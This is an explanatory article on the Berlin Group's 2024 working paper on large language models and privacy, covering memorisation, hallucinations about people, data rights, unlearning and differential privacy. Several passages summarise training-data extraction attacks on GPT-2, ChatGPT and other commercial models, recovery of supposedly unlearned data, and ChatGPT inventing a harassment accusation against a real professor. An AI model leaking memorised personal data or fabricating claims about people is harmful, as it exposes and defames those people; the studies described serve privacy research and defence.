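# The Berlin Group's 2024 Working Paper on Large Language Models

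## Who the Berlin Group is and what it published

The International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology (IWGDPT), which most people in the field call the Berlin Group, brings together regulators from several continents with officials, academics and civil society organisations. Its *Working Paper on Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) is a 75-page study of what text-generating AI systems do with information about people, and how the organisations behind them should protect it. A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text, which enables it to write. ChatGPT, which the US company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on such models. The group adopted the paper in June 2024 and published it on 6 December of that year.

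### The group and how it works

Berlin's data protection commissioner initiated the Berlin Group in 1983 within the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, the worldwide gathering of privacy regulators that is now the Global Privacy Assembly. The group originally worked on telecommunications, and its name still included the word when it presented its *Report from International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications (IWGDPT)* (2017) to the conference. By then its interests had broadened, and the three papers it had adopted over the previous year dealt with biometric logins, e-learning platforms and intelligence gathering. In the report, members described their work as exchanging experiences, discussing issues "in a rather informal atmosphere" and publishing the common views they reached.

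Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI), became chair in March 2021, according to the BfDI's *Berlin Group* page. The secretariat is now at the commissioner's office in Bonn. His successor as commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, was chair when the LLM paper came out and still held the position in 2025.

Participants come from data protection authorities, government agencies, international and non-governmental organisations, and universities. More than 40 members attended the Rome meeting in June 2023, according to the BfDI's *Joint statement on Berlin Group* from that meeting, and more than 50 attended the Ottawa meeting six months later. The BfDI's account of the Ottawa meeting lists Europe, North America, South America and Asia, but not Africa or Oceania, although the BfDI describes participants as coming from all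 regions of the world.

Data protection authorities take turns hosting the regular meetings, and the host prepares each one with the chair. A drafting team presents a text, and the members debate it. If the meeting supports the text, the secretariat opens a written procedure so that absent members can vote too. Publication therefore lags behind the meeting's approval. The Ottawa meeting supported a paper on central bank digital currencies in December 2023, but the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, reported the paper's approval and publication as news from the following meeting, in June 2024.

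The Berlin Group publishes non-binding recommendations. The LLM paper includes a disclaimer that it contains no legal advice and that its views do not necessarily reflect the official policy or position of individual members. A company therefore cannot cite the paper as proof that it complies with the law, and a regulator that voted for the text can still take a different position domestically. The published version gives no vote count and notes no dissent, so a reader cannot tell how firmly any one authority supports a given passage. The paper's influence comes from the standing of the group's members, many of whom enforce binding law in their own countries.

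### From Ottawa to publication

The members first discussed the paper at their 72nd meeting, in Ottawa on 7–8 December 2023, alongside a symposium on privacy and generative AI that the Canadian privacy commissioner had organised. The group was also preparing texts on data sharing and neurotechnology. It put the LLM paper on a "fast track" because the subject was urgent, as the German and Canadian commissioners explained in the BfDI's *Joint statement on Berlin Group* (2024), and aimed to have it ready for adoption at the next meeting. Before then, the chair scheduled a video conference on the draft for 20 March 2024, according to the BfDI's notice *Meeting of the International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology (IWGDPT)*.

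The Berlin Group adopted the LLM paper on schedule at its 73rd meeting, in Oslo on 18–19 June 2024, together with the paper on data sharing. The secretariat then started the written procedure, as it announced on 5 July in the BfDI's *Berlin Group with new projects and working papers* (2024). The LLM paper's title page gives 6 December 2024 as the publication date. Some secondary accounts, including the German law firm Loschelder's *KI und Datenschutz* (2025), instead give 27 December, the date of the press release for both papers, the BfDI's *Berlin Group adopts working papers on LLMs and data sharing* (2024).

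The latest reference in the paper is the European Union's AI Act of 13 June 2024, and much of the technical literature it cites dates from 2023 or earlier. June is therefore a better date than December for judging how current its evidence is.

The paper names no authors, and who wrote it is not public. The joint statement from Ottawa credits the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, with leading the draft on digital currencies, but it credits nobody for the LLM paper. Differences in style suggest that several people wrote the LLM paper, though this is only an inference. The technology chapter quotes Aristotle on ethics and the appendix quotes Wilhelm von Humboldt on language, while the chapter on risks cites its sources in the style of a US law review and relies repeatedly on the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group.

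### The basic terms

The group defines LLMs as very large machine learning systems that produce fluent, "plausible-sounding—but not necessarily true—linguistic content" on almost any topic. Four Canadian privacy regulators used nearly the same wording two years later, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The similarity might mean that Canadians helped draft the 2024 paper, or equally that the investigators borrowed its published definition.

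Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its output. According to IWGDPT, LLMs have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. In an appendix, the group adds up the parameters in each component of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, and gets a total of 175 billion. The range fits the big commercial services but not the small models discussed in the paper's last chapter, which take up several gigabytes on a user's device. Even at half a byte each, a hundred billion parameters would take up about 50 gigabytes.

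Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. It includes much more than names and addresses. A forum post about someone's illness, whether written by the patient or a neighbour, is personal data if a reader could work out who the patient is. Health information also belongs to the "special categories" for which European law sets additional requirements.

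That law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The group takes it as a starting point but acknowledges that many other data protection laws exist around the world and that its own terminology may have to change. A data protection authority (DPA), such as Norway's Datatilsynet, is the public body that supervises and enforces such a law in a country or region.

The paper refers to the responsible parties throughout as "developers" and "deployers" without defining either term. A developer trains or adapts a model, and a deployer offers it or uses it in a service. A hospital that adds a purchased model to its records system is a deployer, while OpenAI is both because it trains its models and runs ChatGPT. The paper nearly always addresses developers and deployers together. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process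 personal data, so a reader has to work out case by case whether that is the developer or the deployer.

Data subjects have rights against whoever processes their data, and three of them matter most for LLMs. Access means obtaining the data an organisation holds about you, along with an account of what it does with them. Rectification means having errors corrected, and erasure means having the data deleted. With an ordinary customer database all three are fairly simple operations. The Canadian investigators describe how OpenAI handled them for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began:

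- Users could download the data in their own account with an export tool. People who asked about the training data, and whom the company could not link to particular passages, learned only whether their name appeared there.
- When ChatGPT made a false statement about someone, the company looked at the case individually. If it could not correct the error, it put the person's details on a blocklist, which kept them out of the answers.
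- A request for deletion led to the same blocklist and to filtering in future training runs. OpenAI told the regulators that it could not feasibly "untrain" an existing model.

In the last two cases, the company acted only if it could verify that the information was about the person asking, which is hard when that person has a common name.

### Aim, readers and structure

The group says it wanted to examine LLMs in depth and from several perspectives, focusing throughout on what they mean for people's privacy. It reasons that DPAs can regulate the technology effectively only if they understand how it works, which risks it brings and which practices reduce those risks. The paper is therefore meant for technologists, policy analysts, lawyers and decision-makers. The group concedes that writing for all of them at once may at first seem likely to cause confusion, but it hopes to give the different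 professions a common starting point for asking each other questions.

Reflecting that priority, the technology chapter and the appendix together fill close to half of the document, while the eight legal principles share about five pages. The paper explains a good deal about how a model learns, which is useful to officials new to the subject, but it offers no detailed test of when training is lawful. The chapters follow the group's usual order, which the BfDI's *Berlin Group presents working paper with recommendations on neurotechnologies* (2025) describes as setting out a technology and its impact, analysing it under existing principles and ending with recommendations.

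The working paper first presents three fictional use cases. Angus, newly vegan, asks an online shop's chatbot for recipes and types in his children's allergies. The chatbot recommends a product without taking the allergies into account and insults overweight people, and Angus is left wondering where the health data went. Bertil, an oncologist who has moved to a new country, uses an LLM to draft his patient reports and only just notices that it has missed the correct diagnosis for a melanoma on a person of colour. He also wonders what happens if a patient withdraws consent for their data to be used in training. Clara, who works at a Holocaust memorial museum, is looking into a model that answers visitors' questions using survivors' testimony. A teacher then overhears it telling a student about an event that never took place.

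The stories are invented, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. They also show how broadly the group understands its subject. The GDPR protects living people, so it doesn't cover much of the testimony in Clara's museum, and the only risks the group lists for that case are disinformation and fake history.

The second part explains how the technology is trained on huge quantities of text, much of it copied from websites, then fine-tuned, and finally used. The third covers risks, including loss of control over personal data, harassment and impersonation, scams, security problems, bias, and false information, whether spread deliberately or by mistake. The group admits that some of these relate less directly to privacy, but includes them partly because some DPAs have consumer protection duties that may cover them.

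The evidence in these wider passages is weaker than their tone suggests. To show that LLMs have accelerated phishing, IWGDPT relies on one security firm's finding that phishing emails rose by more than 1,200% from 2022 to 2023. The rise coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT, but that does not establish how much of it LLMs caused. On bias, the group notes that C4, a filtered collection of web text from Google, still contained the word "swastika" 72,000 times. The word also appears in history lessons, so the count alone is weak evidence of bias. The group gives better evidence when it notes that the filters had removed some LGBT+ content, so an attempt to clean the data had skewed it in a new way.

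Part four sets out the legal principles and technical measures that developers and deployers should apply. The fifth and shortest part covers local LLMs, which run on the user's own phone, computer or home device. The user's input stays within the home network, and the model works offline and can be adapted to one person. But it needs several gigabytes of storage, often twice as much working memory, and a fairly modern processor. The group worries about a two-tier system in which wealthier people get the private version and everyone else has to send their questions to a company's servers. Running a model locally also protects only the privacy of the person using it, not that of the people whose data was used to train it.

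In its conclusion, the group says that DPAs should build their own technical expertise and that legislators drafting AI laws should ensure close cooperation between DPAs and the new AI regulators. It adds that giving both tasks to a single authority could create synergies. That may well be right, but many of the group's members would stand to gain from the arrangement.

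## How personal data enters a model and comes out again

Most of the personal data in a language model comes from text scraped, or automatically copied, from websites. Developers can leave most of the scraping to others. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has collected web pages since 2008 and offers its archive to anyone. According to IWGDPT, the archive is too noisy to train on directly, so developers use filtered versions such as Google's C4 and add books, Wikipedia, computer code and social media posts.

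Few people who post personal information online do so expecting it to be scraped. The group points out that someone else may have posted the information, a confusing privacy setting may have made it public, or a data breach may have exposed it. A jobseeker may have put it on LinkedIn only for employers. Website operators can add an instruction telling crawlers to keep out, but a crawler may ignore it.

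Filtering does little about this, because most filters are designed to remove bad text, not private text. Some apply rules that remove unwanted languages, odd punctuation, leftover web code and offensive words. Others use a classifier, a model trained to distinguish well-edited text from raw web pages. A fluent blog post about a neighbour's illness passes all of these tests. Developers can add tools that search for personal information, but whether information is sensitive often depends on context. In the group's example, a run of 16 digits may or may not be a credit card number. Similarly, a politician's address may be a public office or a private home. A sentence about the drinking habits of a village's only doctor contains no telltale pattern, but everyone in the village would recognise the doctor.

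The group's example of personal data in a training set is LAION-5B, in which an artist found photographs from private medical records in 2022. LAION-5B consists of captioned images used to train image generators, so the case is evidence about scraping in general, not about text models. This single discovery shows that confidential records get in, but not how many. The artist could inspect LAION-5B because it is public. OpenAI, Google and Meta generally keep their training data secret, according to Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* (2024), an explainer from a British campaign group. It adds that what users type into a chatbot can also end up in later answers.

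### From text to parameters

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. IWGDPT divides the procedure into four steps, which the training algorithm repeats over batches of examples:

1. It takes a sequence of text from the training data.
2. It feeds the sequence, minus the last word, into the model, which returns a probability for each possible next word.
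3. It compares those probabilities with the word that actually comes next and calculates the error.
4. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text. The text already contains the correct answer, so nobody has to label it or even read it. If a web page gives a woman's name followed by her phone number, each training pass over that page makes the model a little more likely to produce the right digits after her name.

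Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write the error for a text of *n* tokens as follows:

L(θ) = −log [ f(x₁) × f(x₂ | x₁) × … × f(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and each f is the probability the model gives to the correct token, given the tokens before it. The error falls to zero only when every probability is 1, which means the model recites the training text perfectly. Large models fall well short of this on average because they train on so much text, and many people assumed that they retained no individual passages at all.

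A model that has only been pre-trained mostly just continues documents. When a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it listed similar requests. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, first on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. People then rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model is trained on these rankings to score answers. The developer uses the scores to adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher. The group warns that this process passes the raters' biases on to the LLM. It also cites *Time* magazine's report that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to produce such data.

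Fine-tuning can also bring in new personal data. If a hospital adapts a model to its own patient notes, the notes shape the model's parameters just as web pages did in the original training. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines the risk that a model memorizes personal data that appears only in the inputs, even though its task doesn't require reproducing that data.

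### Memorisation and the early extraction studies

A model has memorised a passage when training has made it unusually likely to produce that passage. Reproducing the passage in an output is called regurgitation, or extraction when researchers provoke it deliberately. To test for extraction, researchers usually give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training text and check whether it produces the other 50, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. Most studies count only exact matches, so they treat a copy with one wrong word as a failure, although it may disclose just as much about a person.

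IWGDPT relies on two extraction studies, both now dated. In one, Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model can reproduce individual training passages even if it predicts new text about as well as its training text. They chose GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, because it was trained on public web pages, so anything they found would already be public. Of the 1,800 outputs they selected as most likely to contain memorised text, 604 did. Because of this selection, the rate of one in three does not apply to ordinary use. Among the 604, 46 named individuals in text other than news, and 32 included contact details, half belonging to private individuals and half to businesses. One output gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

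They also tested how repetition and model size affect memorisation, using links that all appeared on a single web page. The full-size GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version reproduced none without extra help. Some of the text they recovered was no longer on the web pages it came from, since taking down a page does not change the models already trained on it.

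In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested how much an outsider could extract without knowing the training data. For $200 in fees, their attack recovered more than 10,000 different passages from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a ChatGPT model. OpenAI's training data was secret, so they compared the outputs with nine terabytes of web text and could not count passages copied from elsewhere. Of the attack outputs they checked for personal data, 16.9% contained some that also appeared in that web text. With an older technique, only 0.02% of the tokens that ChatGPT produced belonged to copied passages.

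In the same study, the researchers tested how fine-tuning affects memorised text. They took 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced and prompted it with the text before the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages, while a related OpenAI model without the chat training completed 75%. The passages were evidently still in the parameters, and chat training had mainly made them harder to extract. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw in August 2023. Their attack on ChatGPT worked on no other commercial model they tried.

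### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent work on books confirms that commercial models memorise long passages. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial services for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They extracted the text from Gemini and Grok without trying to get around the safeguards. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less. These results do not show how often personal data can be extracted, because a bestseller exists online in many copies and quotations, while a private person's address may appear once.

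A model can sometimes reproduce training text by predicting it correctly, without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers must compare training text with similar text that was not in the model's training data. They did this with Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the passages from its training data and for roughly 1.8% of the other passages, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives.

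This correction matters for personal data because names, addresses and phone numbers are short. A model can guess an employee's email address from the company's usual format, without having memorized it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes tests that control for cues in the prompt. The 10,000 passages from ChatGPT are fairly safe from this objection, since Nasr and colleagues required matches of at least 50 tokens. Their 16.9% figure is probably less safe, at least where it rests on names and other short strings.

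A model can also memorise a passage that nobody will ever see it produce. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90% produces the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts. In tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on books, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability above 10⁻²⁷ could be evidence of memorisation, because comparable text the model had not been trained on stayed below it. That threshold works out at about 29% per token, yet no one could run the model often enough to see such a passage come out. They would call a passage extractable only if it is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. Regulators who ask whether a model contains personal data therefore have to decide whether they mean what it has retained or what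 people can get out of it.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are averages from particular models and methods. In a training set of a trillion tokens, even 0.1% would be a billion tokens. None of these studies measured how much personal data current commercial models release in everyday use, which is the figure a data protection authority would most want.

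### Does removing duplicates expose other data?

Repetition encourages memorisation, so developers can delete duplicate passages before training. IWGDPT calls this good practice but warns that deletion protects the duplicated entry while it "exposes previously-safe data to memorization". It bases the warning on *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022), which it acknowledges studied a different model architecture. The difference goes beyond architecture, because the paper's models classified small images and its main experiment was not about duplicates.

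They used membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. From a set of 50,000 images, they removed the 5,000 that were easiest to detect, then trained new models on the rest. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack had originally detected 1.5% of the training images. After the removal it should have detected 0.1%, but it detected 0.6%. Images that had been safe became the new outliers, like the next layer of an onion. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, also describes this effect of removing the most exposed records.

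The researchers deleted 5,275 duplicate images only as a control, to check whether duplicates caused the effect, and it persisted. Some images became much easier to detect, but the worst affected were remaining copies of the deleted duplicates, which the group expects deduplication to protect. This result is partly a product of the test. While a second copy stays in the data, leaving out the first changes little, so an attacker can hardly tell whether the first was there. The study therefore does not show that deduplication exposes other people's data.

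The group is still right that deduplication is not enough, but the ChatGPT study is better evidence for this than the onion effect. In that study, Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, trained with and without deduplication. They estimated that about 6.76 million passages could be extracted from the larger model either way, and attributed this to the deduplication being too coarse. The onion effect is more relevant to deletion requests, because removing one person's data, for instance by machine unlearning, might leave someone else's more exposed.

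### False statements about people

A model can also output false personal data. IWGDPT traces hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, to the training objective. Pre-training measures how well the model predicts text, not whether the text is true, so the group concludes that LLMs aim at "not truth, but the appearance of truth". Human rankings correct this only in part, because a rater who does not check the facts will favor whichever answer sounds right. This explains why false answers are fluent, but it does not show that they are common, since the most probable continuation is often true. For example, when Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 a street address in San Francisco, it added a correct zip code.

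The group goes further and says that LLMs have "no world model" against which to verify their claims. That is too strong as a general statement. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the predicted moves changed accordingly. Such representations can also be poor. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a model on New York taxi routes. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the map they reconstructed from it contained impossible streets, and it performed badly when it had to take detours. The group is still right that a model on its own has no reliable record of a person's life to check an answer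 against. A service that searches the web first can check its answer against the search results, provided they are right.

The group's main example concerns a real law professor. A user asked ChatGPT about scandals involving law professors and requested quotations from newspapers. ChatGPT replied that a student had accused the professor of sexual harassment, and quoted an article from March 2018. The article did not exist, and nobody had made such an accusation. Ordinary prediction is enough to explain this, since the model could supply a plausible name, incident and source without any of it being true. A careful user would ask for sources, but here the request only made the false answer more convincing.

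The group separates such cases from hallucinations that users invite with their prompts. Meta's Galactica, a model for scientific writing, produced encyclopedia articles on made-up subjects such as the "flux capacitor", and Meta took it offline after three days. For the person concerned, the origin of a falsehood matters more than whether a prompt invited it. Elsewhere, the group imagines a dataset that falsely records that a professor was accused of harassing students. A model trained on it would learn the connection, and correcting the dataset after training would not necessarily change the model's answers. Deleting the false record before the next training run would at least remove the cause. In the ChatGPT case, as the group describes it, there was no false record to delete, which leaves measures such as OpenAI's blocklist.

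GPT-2 also produced falsehoods by wrongly combining fragments of its training data. Carlini and colleagues report that it wrote a news story about a real murder from 2013 but blamed the killing on a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. Cleaning up the data would not have prevented this, because only the combination was false. Answers also vary between attempts, because a service usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the degree of randomness. Someone who asks a chatbot about themselves and finds nothing wrong cannot be sure that the next user will get the same answer.

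Error rates depend heavily on the model and the question. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives results for PersonQA, a set of questions about people that OpenAI uses to provoke hallucinations. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini, against 16% for the older o1. The test is deliberately hard and OpenAI has since released newer models, so these are not error rates for today's chatbots in everyday use. But they show that a newer model can hallucinate more about people than an older one.

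An accusation invented by one model can also end up in the training data of another. IWGDPT describes a cycle in which chatbot output spreads online and scrapers collect it for the next round of training. If someone had posted ChatGPT's answer about the professor without a correction, a later model could have trained on it as if a journalist had written it.

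## What the paper says about people's rights and developers' duties

Developers and deployers must ensure that people can access, rectify and erase their personal data, and opt out of its use. IWGDPT treats this as a basic requirement, above all for children's data and special categories of data. But people can use these rights only if they know that a developer holds their data, and those whose data was scraped often don't know. The group adds that LLMs make it hard to explain an automated decision, such as one on a loan, although the GDPR entitles people to see how it was reached.

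Some developers run online portals for requests, but the group found "little public evidence" of how far these portals give people what they ask for. Researchers have tested how other businesses handle such requests. *Let My Data Go* (2026), a study of data brokers, lists earlier tests in which popular websites and businesses responded to between 55% and 93% of researchers' GDPR requests. A response may still be a refusal, so these figures are an upper limit on success. In some of the tests, the researchers first gave the company details of an invented person, so they knew what it should return. This method would work for a chatbot account, but less well for scraped data, because a tester who plants a web page can't be sure that a crawler picked it up.

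### One person, three requests

For example, a forum page in a model's training data might name a physiotherapist, give her mobile number and falsely claim that she lost her licence. She might then ask the developer to give her access to her data, correct the false claim and delete the number.

| Request | Training data | Parameters | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A search for her name finds the page, along with pages about her namesakes. It misses text that describes her without naming her. | There is no entry to look up. Tests can show whether the model links her name to a particular number. | The developer can question the model about her and send her the answers, but other users may get different ones. |
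| Correction | The developer can remove or amend the claim before training the next model. | The existing model stays the same unless the developer retrains or edits it. | A filter can block the false claim, but it does not teach the model the truth. |
| Deletion | The developer can delete its copy of the page. The next crawl may collect the page again. | Retraining without the page removes its influence. Cheaper methods may leave traces. | A filter can block the number, but the developer has to keep the number, or her name, to know what to block. |

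Access to the parameters is difficult because the model stores no separate record about her. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, proposes a partial solution. The method compares the probability a model assigns to a true statement about a person with the probabilities it assigns to false alternatives, such as other occupations. If the true statement is the most probable, the method counts the link as learned. Staufer tested 200 people on 15 models and found that the models had memorised more about people with a larger web presence, and that larger models had memorised more. The tester has to know the true answer already, so the physiotherapist could check whether the model has learned her number, but she could not get a list of everything it has learned about her.

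Deletion raises a different problem. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a confusion between removal, which means that the data no longer influence the model's parameters, and suppression, which means that they no longer appear in its output. A developer can achieve either without the other. A filter suppresses the physiotherapist's number but leaves the model unchanged. A model retrained without her page could still produce her number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. This is very unlikely for a full number, but much more likely for something that a model can infer. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a user who types in a person's address and other details, and a model that infers the person's state of health from what it learned about similar people.

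OpenAI's blocklist, which the Canadian investigators described, suppresses information rather than deleting it. Whether suppression satisfies a right to erasure is a legal question, but developers should at least tell people in the portal whether their information will be suppressed or deleted. The Berlin Group does not call for this.

### Can a model forget?

Retraining a model from scratch for every deletion request is rarely practical. The energy alone can cost several million dollars, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025). Machine unlearning methods are meant to be cheaper, and the IWGDPT describes two kinds.

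In exact unlearning, the developer splits the training data into subsets, trains a sub-model on each and combines the sub-models into one system. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the sub-model trained on that data. This removes the data as surely as full retraining, but the developer has to build the system that way from the start. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can apply it afterwards to a model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. It also saves little retraining when a person's details are scattered across many subsets.

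Approximate unlearning changes the parameters of a finished model. Many methods run training in reverse, adjusting the parameters to increase the error on the passages to be unlearned while trying to preserve performance on other text. This takes less computation, but it does not guarantee that the information is gone. The group also describes several techniques for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. One, FedEraser, stores every participant's past updates so that the developer can reconstruct the model without one participant. This does not help people whose data was scraped, since they were never participants.

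The group concludes that the field "remains too nascent" to say how effective unlearning will be. Its main evidence that deleted information can survive is a study by Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* They edited an open model, GPT-J, to delete single facts, then tried to recover them. They counted an attempt as successful if the right answer was among 20 candidates. They succeeded up to 38% of the time with access to the model's internal activity, and up to 29% of the time by rephrasing the question. One defence cut the success rate to 2.4% for attempts using internal activity, but left it at about 28% for rephrasing. With another editing method and set of questions, they recovered 89% of the facts.

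Patil and colleagues tested quick edits to a finished model, but the group cites their study right after discussing "extensive retraining", which gives the impression that even costly retraining may fail. The study also used general facts with one-word answers instead of personal data. Twenty guesses are much more likely to include the right country than the right phone number, so the study's percentages do not apply to the physiotherapist's case.

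Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied a case closer to hers. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise them. They then used five approximate methods to make the model forget some of the information. In one setting, the model answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, yet the researchers could still recover up to 97% of the postcodes it had supposedly forgotten. This is the worst result they highlight, and it required access to the model's internals, which an ordinary chatbot user lacks but anyone who downloads an open model has.

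Other recent tests gave mixed results. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, and earlier researchers had found that this could bring back forgotten knowledge. Hu and colleagues found that compression restored little of the private data in their test. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) was also fairly resistant to compression. Its score for word-for-word memorisation stayed below 1 after compression on a test with books, although it rose from 1.1 to 5.8 on one with news. In *BLADE* (2026), researchers report a method that scored 0.97 on a test with invented biographies, against 0.83 for the next best, but the method became less effective when they trained the model on the deleted material again. That is less worrying than the postcode result, because such training would teach the material even to a model that had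 never seen it.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods on four models and measured how much each one changed the parameters' sensitivity to different texts. Methods that seemed from their test scores to remove knowledge equally well had changed the models in quite different ways. In tests on removing hazardous knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, three methods left this sensitivity almost unchanged, and another affected the target material no more than related material that the model should have kept. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that a change in sensitivity doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. But someone enforcing a deletion request has reason to suspect suppression if the model has barely changed.

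The group's conclusion therefore still holds two years later. Bogen and colleagues go further and doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, but they expect it to be useful as part of a reasonable effort.

### Seven principles

IWGDPT covers data subject rights and lists seven principles for developers and deployers. Some of its advice is specific enough for an auditor to check, but some only restates the law.

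| Principle | What the group asks for | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | A valid legal ground for processing, including for publicly accessible data, and compliance with other laws such as copyright | No, this restates the law |
| Purpose limitation | A detailed and specific purpose for each stage, such as training a core model or adapting it | Yes, by looking for a stated purpose at every stage |
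| Data minimisation | Removal of personal information as early as possible, including from datasets that others collected | Partly, as the group doesn't define how much removal is enough |
| Transparency | Information on what data the developer collects and why, its sources, the steps taken to remove personal information, and how reliable the output is | Yes, item by item |
| Security | Protection during storage and development and after release | Partly, as the group names attacks but no test to pass |
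| Accountability | The ability to demonstrate compliance | No, this restates the law |
| Accuracy | A process for updating the model when errors in the training data come to light, and warnings to users about known weaknesses | Yes, though having a process does not mean that it works |

The Berlin Group notes that the GDPR offers six lawful bases for processing personal data, but it doesn't work through which of them could cover training on scraped text. It adds that data protection authorities depend partly on the courts for this question. If judges find that scraping for training infringes copyright, the processing may also fail the GDPR's requirement of lawfulness.

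Data minimisation limits processing to what is "necessary", and the group admits that this is hard to determine for a system that needs enormous amounts of text. A developer can always argue that more data would improve the model. The advice to remove personal information early partly avoids this problem, because an auditor can check whether the developer ran a removal tool without first deciding how much text the model needed.

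The paper's transparency advice includes clear, up-to-date consent mechanisms, which should explain how the service protects people's rights in prompts, training and outputs. These can help people who use a chatbot, but not the physiotherapist on the forum page, who never sees a consent screen.

On security, the group names prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model. It mentions that many companies hire or assign people to attack their own systems, a practice called red teaming, but does not recommend it.

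In practice, accuracy is the most demanding of the seven duties. The group suggests refining or retraining the model when someone discovers false or outdated training data, but it also describes retraining as slow and costly and unlearning as unproven. A developer could satisfy an auditor with a written procedure for holding corrections until the next model, while the current one keeps repeating the false claim about the physiotherapist for months.

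### Choosing and cleaning the data

The group distinguishes public data from data that is merely publicly accessible. People create public data, such as government datasets and Wikipedia contributions, to be widely shared and reused. A social media post or product review may be open to everyone, but its author wrote it with a particular setting in mind. The group advises developers to choose sources whose contributors would expect their data to be used for training models. It cites research showing that social media users may object even to academics using their posts without consent.

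Careful selection addresses privacy risks at the source, and engineers who know their data can also spot copyright problems. But it takes a lot of time, and even public data can contain private details. The distinction itself also has a problem, because the person who shares information is often not the person it concerns. A Wikipedia editor expects others to reuse a biography, but its subject may never have wanted one. Still, together with the duty to disclose sources, the advice lets an auditor ask why the developer thought people would expect each source to be used this way.

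The next step is to remove sensitive information with automated tools. These can flag passages for human review, delete them or replace the details, for example by changing every address to "123 Main St". The group considers this an efficient way to remove a large share of sensitive data, but warns that the tools struggle with context and should be only one of several measures. It doesn't set a maximum error rate for the tools.

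Developers can apply similar tools to a model's output. The group says these filters make the same mistakes and leave what the model learned in place. Bogen and colleagues add that a filter must be able to detect the information it blocks, so information removed from the model may remain elsewhere in the system. But filters are quick and inexpensive to apply, and no other measure here could help the physiotherapist within days.

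### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of a computation such as training. The group calls it the only approach with provable guarantees. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S]

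Adding or removing the record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and at ε = 0 the record makes no difference.

For ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4, which is a real limit but not a very reassuring one. If a model trained without the physiotherapist's record has a 1% chance of revealing a certain number, a model trained with it has at most a 7.4% chance. Similarly, someone who starts out 50% sure that her record was in the data can become at most 88% sure after studying the model.

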